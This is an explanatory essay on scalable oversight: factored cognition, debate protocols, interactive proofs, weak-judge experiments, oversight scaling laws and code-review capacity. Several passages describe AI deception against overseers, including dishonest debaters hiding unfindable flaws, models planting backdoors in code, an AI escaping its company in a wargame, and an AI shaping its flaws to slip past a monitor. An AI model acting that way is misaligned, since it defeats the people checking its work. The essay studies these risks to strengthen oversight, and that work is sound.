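for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. Suppose that the program has designed a computer, and the question is whether the design contains a working back door. The overseer puts the chance at 5 percent, while the program's behaviour suggests that it would say 90. A person who is sure that the overseer passes will still say 5 percent after hearing both figures, because the overseer has already taken account of anything useful that the program knows. If the second figure would worry her, then she doesn't really think that the overseer knows everything the program does.

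Christiano hopes that the overseer would only have to be a constant factor larger than the program, much as a universal machine can run other machines with a modest slowdown. But the overseer has to do more than copy the program's steps. For example, a program might make predictions by simulating, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. A patient group could reproduce the movement of every atom without finding out that Alice is about to leave. It would also need hypotheses that connect atoms to people. Christiano hopes that these would be little harder to find than the simulation. He is much more worried about programs that work for no reason that anyone can state.

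Meeting this standard would answer Yudkowsky, but low-bandwidth overseers have trouble meeting it. Restricting a person's view takes away some of what she knows, so the restricted overseer fails the standard from an ordinary person's viewpoint. She could pass only from the viewpoint of someone equally ignorant, and Christiano admits that trusting such a viewpoint risks begging the question. He calls the definition preliminary and thinks none of the practical schemes he lists would meet it without further ideas.

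### What happened when people tried it

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea with human participants. Its *Progress update* (July 2018) describes the aim as answering hard questions in pieces, using participants "who don't know the big picture". Ought called this factored cognition and built an app, Mosaic, in which people answered questions by asking sub-questions. Its next *Progress update* (December 2018) introduces a looser game, Relay, meant to show how people would divide up a problem if nobody imposed that structure.

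In Relay, people worked on maths problems in ten-minute turns. In the discussion under *Solving math problems by relay*, one contributor recalls a problem about primes that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. One person could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The contributor came away thinking mostly about how to leave better notes, since each new player has to read what the others have done before adding anything.

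Ought's *What we do and why* (October 2019) reports that Ought could now gather substantial evidence, a point it had hoped to reach in early 2019. More than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week. Ought had switched from producing answers in pieces to evaluating an expert's work in pieces, with judges who could read only 650 characters, or about a hundred words. It was also testing language models that split up questions, and these got 30 percent right on a set of questions that take several web searches to answer.

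In an experiment that Ought described in early 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews. Each argument had one to five steps, and each participant saw only one step, without the review. They caught some false claims because one of the steps was implausible by itself. But they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle. Disagreement matters more as arguments get longer. If people judge each step correctly four times out of five, they will get all five steps of an argument right only about a third of the time.

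Ought thought that clearer guidelines, larger trees and more kinds of evidence would help. It later turned to building a research assistant called Elicit, so its experiments neither confirmed nor refuted Christiano's idea. They could hardly have done either, because they used a few dozen people and short arguments, whereas he imagines trees of billions.

Language models make larger trees practical. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* describes early experiments with GPT-3, a 2020 model that was bad at arithmetic, in which splitting up calculations let it do toy tasks it otherwise couldn't. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a model can work out 47 × 30 and 47 × 6 separately, then add 1,410 and 282.

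In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further, using a small, cheap language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has less than one chance in 20,000 of completing the first 10,000 without a mistake. So they had several fresh copies of the model vote on each move. Each copy was given only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

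This is good evidence that many unreliable workers can carry out a very long task. But the experimenters had supplied the rule, and the copies only had to apply it. Voting removed their errors because different copies mostly made them in different places. It would not have corrected a wrong rule, because every copy would have followed it.

### Which tasks come apart

Tasks divide well when each piece has a definite answer that people can check without looking at the rest. Formal proofs are the best case, because whether a step is valid depends only on the rules and the earlier steps. Searching a million documents for a particular name is just as easy to divide.

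Christiano thinks that even recognising a cat in a picture can be divided into small judgements. The picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, there is an ear on the left because two lines meet there at about 60 degrees, and so on down to single pixels. In a passage that Saunders quotes, he describes trying this in three rounds of a game between two debaters and a judge. People don't see cats this way, so a group that worked like this would replace human vision rather than use it.

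Research is harder to divide among many people. If a scientist has only a week and needs all of it to absorb her predecessors' findings, she will hand on the notes without adding anything to them. Christiano has answered that people can pass on anything they can write down formally, and that intuition only helps them get faster to conclusions they could have reached by formal steps. That seems right about calculus, Yudkowsky's example. But, as Yudkowsky objected, a group that manipulates formulas without the intuition may not notice what the formulas are being used for.

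Overseeing a plan often requires checking how its parts fit together. Suppose an AI proposes new wiring for a hospital. One person checks the operating theatres and finds that generator 2 will take over if the mains fail. Another checks intensive care and finds the same. Each is right about their own area, so both approve the plan, but generator 2 can supply only one of the two areas.

A third person could find the fault in a minute if somebody asked her which wards rely on generator 2 and how much power they draw. So people can divide up the check once someone has thought of the question. Without that question, a group can try checking every combination of parts. A language model could get through all 499,500 pairs in a plan with 1,000 parts, but there are also about 166 million groups of three. An electrician who had seen the whole drawing would probably start with the generators.

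## How can a weak judge check the work of a stronger machine?

A judge doesn't have to think of the right question if a machine can point her to it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The number 1,022,117, for example, is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 169 divisions, but anyone who is told that the answer is 1,009 × 1,013 can confirm it with one multiplication. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a lifetime.

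A person who can multiply but not factor can still check a machine's factoring by multiplying the factors together. But a claim that something doesn't exist, such as "this plan has no dangerous flaw", usually has no short proof to check.

### Questions that catch a liar

A judge who asks questions can check more than one who only reads. Suppose a waiter can't taste any difference between two wines, but a customer insists that there is one. In the kitchen, the waiter tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour, then asks the customer to name it. A bluffer will be right about half the time, so his chance of naming 20 glasses in a row correctly is less than one in a million. If the customer gets all 20 right, the waiter has good reason to believe that the wines differ, even though he still can't taste the difference.

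In an interactive proof, a judge with limited time who can toss coins exchanges messages with a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. IP is the class of problems whose answers such a judge can check with only a tiny chance of error. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that IP = PSPACE. A prover can therefore convince a judge that the first player wins a long board game, even if the judge could not work this out alone.

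The method turns the original claim into a claim about the sum of a huge number of terms. A small example uses the formula f(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy. The prover must give the total of f over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the correct total is 10. Suppose the prover says 12.

1. The judge asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x alone. The true formula is 8x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1. These add up to 10, so a prover who said 12 has to send a false formula, such as 10x + 1.
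2. The judge picks a random value for x, say 17. The false formula gives 171.
3. The judge works out that f(17, 0) + f(17, 1) is 51 + 86, or 137, and knows that the prover lied.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the judge picks x at random from a million numbers, the judge will miss a false formula at most one time in a million. The judge could simply add up four terms, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 terms, and the judge still needs only about 100 rounds.

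This works because f has a value at 17, even though only 0 and 1 meant anything in the original question. Human judgement gives no answer for inputs like 17. If 1 means a plan includes a backup generator and 0 means it doesn't, nobody can say how safe the plan is at 17. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgement as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it works. They point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box.

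### Two machines and one judge

A weak judge can also check a stronger machine's work with the help of a second machine, instead of the algebra that Shamir used. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs, Alice and Bob, to argue before a human judge, and rewarding the winner. In one example, they debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the express passport service takes only two weeks. Each debater makes only the point that it thinks will decide the matter, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the price of flights.

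"AI Safety via Debate" compares this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell which of two professional moves is better, but can count the score once the professionals have played the game out.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Without any debate, this judge can settle problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can settle problems in NP by checking a solution she supplies. If Bob may then reply, Alice needs a statement that the judge will accept whatever he says. Each further exchange may let the judge settle harder problems. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's method, competition between two machines can also help a judge who relies on a black box.

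### A dispute about a million numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers, and the same method works for a bank's accounts. Suppose a ledger lists 1,048,576 payments that total $50,000,000, but Alice claims the total is $50,000,100. A judge adding one payment a second would need about 12 days of nonstop work to check her claim.

Instead, the judge asks Alice for the totals of the first half and the second half. These have to add up to $50,000,100, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

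| Rounds completed | Payments still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, Alice has committed to a claim about one payment, such as that payment 700,001 was for $150. The judge looks it up in the ledger and finds that it was for $50. Spreading the false $100 over several payments would only have given Bob more wrong figures to choose from. If Alice had told the truth from the start, every figure Bob pointed to would have been right, and the last one would have matched the ledger. Either way, the judge does 20 additions and looks up one number.

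*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge needs to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation of 1,048,576 yes-or-no steps, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 binary digits to learn which step Bob means, then three more for its result and the two values that went into it. The paper proves that, for every problem that debates of polynomial length can settle, the number of digits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. It also proves that no judge can do much better when the answer depends on every digit of the input. But these results count only what the judge reads, not how long it takes to assess, and one step in a dispute about medicine might take a doctor a week.

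### What the first theorem assumes

The 2018 theorem makes four assumptions:

- Both debaters play perfectly.
- The judge is right about every small step.
- The debaters can split any disputed claim until the pieces are small enough to judge.
- Both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds. They also need the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Two copies of one AI would be equally strong, but they might share blind spots.

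The judge may have to check a step whose terms she doesn't know. The paper describes a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one AI says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate ends with a single inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints", neither of which the judge has heard of. She may still be able to check its logical form, just as anyone can see that if all glorps are blue and this is a glorp, then this is blue. The paper expects readers to find this unsettling, and it asks whether a debater could hide a flaw in such a step without the judge noticing.

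Some claims also can't easily be checked one part at a time. If Alice simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads, the sequence as a whole is highly implausible, but Bob can't point to a wrong toss because each one could have come up heads.

### Honest debaters with limited time

Unlimited computing power is the least realistic of these assumptions, and an honest debater may need it more than a dishonest one does. In the 2018 version, the honest debater might have to run an exponentially long calculation to work out its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this requirement in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

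In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob picks one step, and a human judges that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The method is meant for tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but experts can't read every draft that an AI produces in training.

The rules also cover the coin tosses. For each random event, Alice and a separate copy of Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. The result is the sum of the two numbers without its whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. This result is random if either side chooses at random, so Alice can't arrange for 100 heads when Bob's copies do.

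The same rules can handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose the AIs are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out one study, saying that 75 percent of people would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, a group of people vote on the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent. This takes little work only if small errors in such percentages don't add up to a large error in the final result.

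The drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's calculation may be short while the version humans can check is far too long for the AI to produce. For example, a chess program might evaluate a position in one pass through a neural network, but justifying the result move by move could take billions of lines. In the dispute over the ledger, Alice only had to write out the parts that Bob challenged, so theorists would still like to make that kind of debate work.

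### Flaws that nobody can find

The ledger was easy for Bob because he could add up both halves himself. The honest side can't always do this. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and repaired several faults in the rules. But they reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could still often produce an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

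Prime numbers provide an example. Suppose N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. Bob can quickly tell that she is wrong. If N were an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N would leave a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2^14, or 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so 15 isn't prime, though the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. Computers use a more reliable version of this test, which is fast even for 600-digit numbers.

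Alice now argues that N has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could follow the false claims down to the factor, which nobody knows how to find quickly. If he guesses, his chance of still following a false claim halves each round, and this debate would last about 1,000 rounds. Alice can't find the factor either, but she can make her argument without it.

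In this case the judge could run the test for primes too. The example represents disputes in which the AIs can tell that a conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge how they know. The judge can't take Bob's word that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. They first published the method in 2025, and a revised version in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

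1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them, which also fixes how likely each one is to be true.
4. If these probabilities don't fit the one Bob gave for the larger claim, Alice can gain points by correctly saying whether that earlier figure was too high or too low.
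5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim.
6. At the lowest level a human judges the claim. Alice gains points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.

The stakes rise from round to round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can make up for her earlier losses.

Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither AI can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice gains much only if she chooses a claim on which he is badly wrong, but she will probably choose a true one, where he is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw among ten parts again in the next round, he will be off by about one point, so she now gains very little from a flaw that nobody can find.

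But a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a sound argument. Given a correct proof of 100 steps, Bob can say that the theorem is certainly false and still give each step a 99 percent chance of being right, because the error might be in only one step. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever step she chooses, Bob's estimate for it is off by only one percentage point.

The method therefore needs arguments that can withstand small doubts. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors coincide,

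probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. The paper contrasts such arguments with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds do. That claim fails only if at least a sixth of all the studies are flawed, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4.

The main theorem shows that if Alice is honest, can answer every smaller claim, and has a stable way of splitting the question, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. It also shows that if she answers only a fraction of questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average to roughly that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1). This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts. Rewarding Alice for points in training should therefore push her towards correct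 answers.

An unstable argument loses the debate even when it is sound, so a lack of stability makes the method less useful but doesn't make it accept false claims. One proposal is for AIs to prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest.

Other conditions are more worrying. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so an AI could satisfy it and still be wrong about the one plan that matters. The computing power Bob needs grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in a round, and that factor is about a billion when q is 10. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that uses the true answers at every step. Nobody could carry out that procedure on questions whose answers they don't know, so developers would still have to find Bob by ordinary training.

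### Arguments that can lose a few pieces

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler approach to the same kind of argument. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a certain method, and lists 66 that she says do. If most of the papers don't support it, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so Bob can pick one at random and have a better than one in four chance of hitting a false claim without knowing which are false.

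If Alice says that exactly 50 of the papers support the method, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance might be only one in 50. Under the new rules, Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

When the argument has several levels, Bob repeats the random choice at each one. If ρ is at most 4 at every level of a three-level argument, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice in a false claim, so 300 debates would catch her about 99 percent of the time. Checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements if there were 99 claims at each step. The guarantee on Bob's chance of catching Alice holds for every individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for each AI whatever the other one does, so developers wouldn't have to train Bob against one particular Alice.

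Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Bob and the judge together have to consult that judgement about ρ^d times. For an argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 1,000, and they can do little better than check steps at random. To escape this limit as Shamir's method does, somebody would have to "read the code" of human judgement. Li and colleagues think that is implausible, though they don't rule out another way around the limit.

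### Learning what the judge will accept

Even when a winning strategy exists, the AIs have to learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance what the judge will accept. After each debate, the debaters find out the verdict but never the right answer.

The usual way of scoring Bob can then fail, because every reply loses to an unbeatable argument from Alice. If Bob cares only about the worst case, he has no reason to prefer good objections to useless ones. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer and a weak argument. If Bob's replies are useless, she wins with that argument every time and never changes it. Penalising Bob only for debates he could have won solves this, and Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

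In another example, even debaters scored this way can be wrong half the time, while a cooperating pair makes at most one mistake. The authors suggest that developers try training AIs to cooperate. But Irving and colleagues had already rejected rewarding both debaters for honesty, because the two could agree on consistent lies. The newer paper assumes that its cooperating debaters want the right answer, and an overseer can't assume that about a real AI.

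The judge's mistakes can also lead the AIs to make many more. For every d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which the AIs make at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge gets k debates wrong, the number of mistakes the AIs make can grow in proportion to d × k. An AI that learns from debates may never get its error rate close to the judge's, whereas one that learns from labelled answers can eventually make errors at about the same rate as the labels.

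They also doubt the assumption, made in most of this theory, that the gap between people and AIs is mainly one of computing power. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, seems to solve a very hard computational problem, but it probably does so by having learned what real proteins are like. Debate can break a long calculation into short steps, but it helps less when the judge lacks a fact and can't look it up. As Irving and colleagues put it, a debate about whether a coin landed heads isn't useful if the debaters never reveal the coin.

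So a weaker mind can sometimes check a stronger one. However clever Alice becomes, payment 700,001 is still $50, and the judge can still read it. The theorems extend this to much harder questions, but only when their conditions hold. In the hospital example, generator 2 can't supply both the operating theatres and intensive care. If an honest Bob notices this, he only has to name the generator and the two areas, and the judge can add up the power they draw. If he can't find the problem, the judge is still protected, because any argument that depends so heavily on one generator fails under the newer rules. But it would fail even if the generator were big enough.

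## How does oversight weaken as the gap in ability grows?

The theorems about debate assume a judge who is right about every small step. Real judges get tired, miss things and fall for arguments that sound good. Researchers have measured how much these failings matter by asking people and weaker AI models to judge the work of stronger models, on questions whose answers the researchers know.

A judge may be weaker than the debaters because the judge has less information or less ability. A debater can supply missing information by quoting a contract the judge hasn't read, but quoting it won't help a judge who has read it and can't follow it.

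### Missing text and missing skill

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models argue over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. After a debate, AI judges got 76 percent of the questions right and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent for judges who saw only the question and the possible answers. But the debaters' main advantage over the judges was access to the story.

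Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues added problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the gains on such tasks were weak or absent. Both 2024 studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse under consultancy when experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser would usually argue for the answer it thought right, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of debate.

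Elasky and colleagues let the models argue for their own opinions. One model proposed an answer and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from grids of coloured squares. The judge's score, out of 100, averages how well it identified correct answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

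| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge's gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

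The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and the two smallest changes could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge with the widest gap to close, was among those that gained most. So a judge that solves only one puzzle in eight can still benefit a lot from a critic that solves five in eight.

In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

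Even where debate worked, the judge was only about as accurate as the critic. None of the critics had been told to mislead the judge, so the results don't show how a weak judge would perform against a capable critic trying to mislead it.

### Judges who start out mistaken

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on subjects that few of them knew much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a pair of statements, one true and one false. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. The judges lacked knowledge, but the experiment did not withhold a text from them.

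Individual judges chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Debate clearly corrected some people, though random guessing would have scored 50 percent. Small groups that voted, giving more weight to confident members, reached 65.3 percent.

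Judgements made with more confidence were also more likely to be right. Those that people rated at 85 or more out of 100 for confidence were right three quarters of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. An overseer could act on these judgements and treat the rest as "unknown", but this would leave most questions undecided.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, no better than guessing, after two stronger models argued in front of it. Adding more judges of the same kind didn't solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy dropped from 49 to 44 percent.

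A cooperative format may suit weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average than with debate, but two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The weak judges gain by leaving more of the work to the AIs, which is dangerous if the AIs agree on something false.

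### Four games and a rating

Those experiments each compared a few models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out how fast success falls as the gap widens. In each of four games, a "guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. The researchers gave every model a rating in each role, as chess federations do for players. If the guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, then

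probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. The paper then compares these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The last column shows the guard's calculated success rate against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher.

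| Game | What the guard has to do | What the guard lacks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one killer in a group by discussion | Information about who it is | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose between two debaters' answers | Knowledge of the answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Ability, since it can read all the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | Information about the AI's plans | 9.4% |

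The debate figure is much higher than the other three, but a judge would score 50 percent by guessing. All four figures come from lines fitted to the results, not from matches between models exactly 400 points apart.

A wider gap affected the guard differently from test to test. Stronger judges chose better in debates, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often, mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. The guard was about as likely to spot a working flaw whichever model had written it. The models cheated because the researchers had told them to, and many of the flaws would have been obvious to a person.

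The percentages already allow for help from models of intermediate ability. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks one stronger still. Suppose that, in some game, a guard as able as its opponent has a 400-point rating advantage, and that each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating. The guard then has an even chance of beating an AI 400 points more able. With one model halfway between them, each of the two guards has a 200-point advantage and wins 76 percent of the time, so both succeed 58 percent of the time. With two models in between, the chance of overall success drops to 56 percent, because three guards have to succeed.

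If equally able players each win half the time, passing trust up a chain makes success less likely. A single overseer facing a 400-point gap wins 9 percent of the time, while a chain of two succeeds only 6 percent. A chain therefore helps only with tasks that already favour the overseer.

### The price of agreeing on many things

Even an overseer who never misjudges an argument has to make sure that the AI is aiming at what people want. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi calculated how much people and AIs would have to tell each other to agree on what that is.

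In his model there are N participants, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The participants know different things about the situation they are in, so they expect different scores. They agree once any two of them expect nearly the same score on every objective, differing by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi proved that for some objectives and some starting beliefs, no way of communicating can achieve this with fewer bits than a constant times

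M × N² × log(1/ε)

The logarithm is there because someone who wants to convey a number between 0 and 1 to the nearest thousandth needs about ten yes-or-no answers, since ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Take one person and one AI, and suppose that each objective costs ten answers and the person gives one every ten seconds:

| Objectives | Answers needed | Time at ten seconds an answer |
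|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | under 2 minutes |
| 100 | 1,000 | nearly 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 7 working weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 14 working years |

The bound counts every pair of participants, so ten of them would pay about 45 times as much as two.

Most of the assumptions in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) make agreement easier than it would be in real life. The participants are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, receive every message intact and never misreport what they think. The bound holds even for them, so smarter AI won't remove it.

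But the bound is also a worst case, in which agreeing on one objective doesn't make it easier to agree on the next. Human values are more closely related than that. An AI that has learned that people hate being lied to by doctors can guess how they feel about being lied to by lawyers. Ten million bits is also only a little over a megabyte, roughly the text of two novels, and language models have been trained on vastly more text than that about what people like and dislike. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. His theorem does show that nobody can settle a million unrelated objectives by asking about them one at a time, but it supports his conclusion only if human values are about as numerous and unrelated as the objectives in his worst case, which he hasn't shown.

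A second bound also depends on the number of situations, D. It applies to methods in which participants first reconcile their starting assumptions and each message changes their beliefs by a limited amount. If those assumptions begin a distance ν apart, each pair must exchange about Dν + log(1/ε) bits per objective, apart from a constant. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion situations, so with ν at 0.1 the number of bits rises from ten to more than 100 million. Nayebi adds that AIs trained on limited samples will seldom encounter the rare situations in which mistakes are disastrous. He advises overseers to focus on a short list of objectives and the most dangerous situations, since they can't cover everything.

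### Hours of attention

Oversight takes up people's working hours. Suppose that an AI company has 100 engineers who can each review code carefully for three hours a day, at 300 lines an hour. They can read 90,000 lines a day. If the company's AI agents write 3 million lines a day, the engineers can read 3 percent of the code, and reading all of it would take more than 3,000 reviewers. If the agents' output doubles, the share that the 100 engineers can read falls to 1.5 percent.

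The figure of 3 million is made up, but the trend is real. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Bodkin and colleagues also studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's output nearly tripled, rising by 183 percent. Over the same period, the number of comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of its former level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Together, these figures imply that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before, or slightly more,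 so their attention hardly grew while the amount of code rose sharply. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and the two trends don't cover exactly the same code.

Much of that code is probably no harder to understand than code people write. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more work than people can check long before it produces work that experts can't understand. The Riemann proof was an extreme case of the same problem.

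An hour of review may also become less useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who leave the work to AI for long enough also lose the skill they need to check it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

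The most obvious way to make better use of the reviewers' time is to choose what they read. Suppose the 3 million lines arrive as 30,000 changes of 100 lines each, and 20 changes contain a serious flaw. The reviewers can read 900 changes. If they pick at random, they will find 0.6 flawed changes a day on average. If a monitoring program ranks the changes by how suspicious they look, and 15 of the flawed ones are among the top 900, careful reviewers can find 25 times as many flaws in the same time. They will still miss five, and an AI that knew how the program worked could try to make its other flaws look like those five. Cryptographic results show that a monitor with far less computing power than the system it monitors cannot catch everything.

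### Asking people to explain the work

People can approve code without understanding it, so the number of approvals doesn't measure how much they understand. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would test the staff of AI companies directly.

An auditor, preferably from outside the company, picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it before meeting the people responsible for it. The meeting lasts up to ninety minutes, and they get too little notice to learn what they should already have known. They have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them has to give an adequate answer.

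The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. If work fails, the company cannot release anything that depends on it until its staff fix the problem. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release. A poor grade must not count against anyone's career, since that would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

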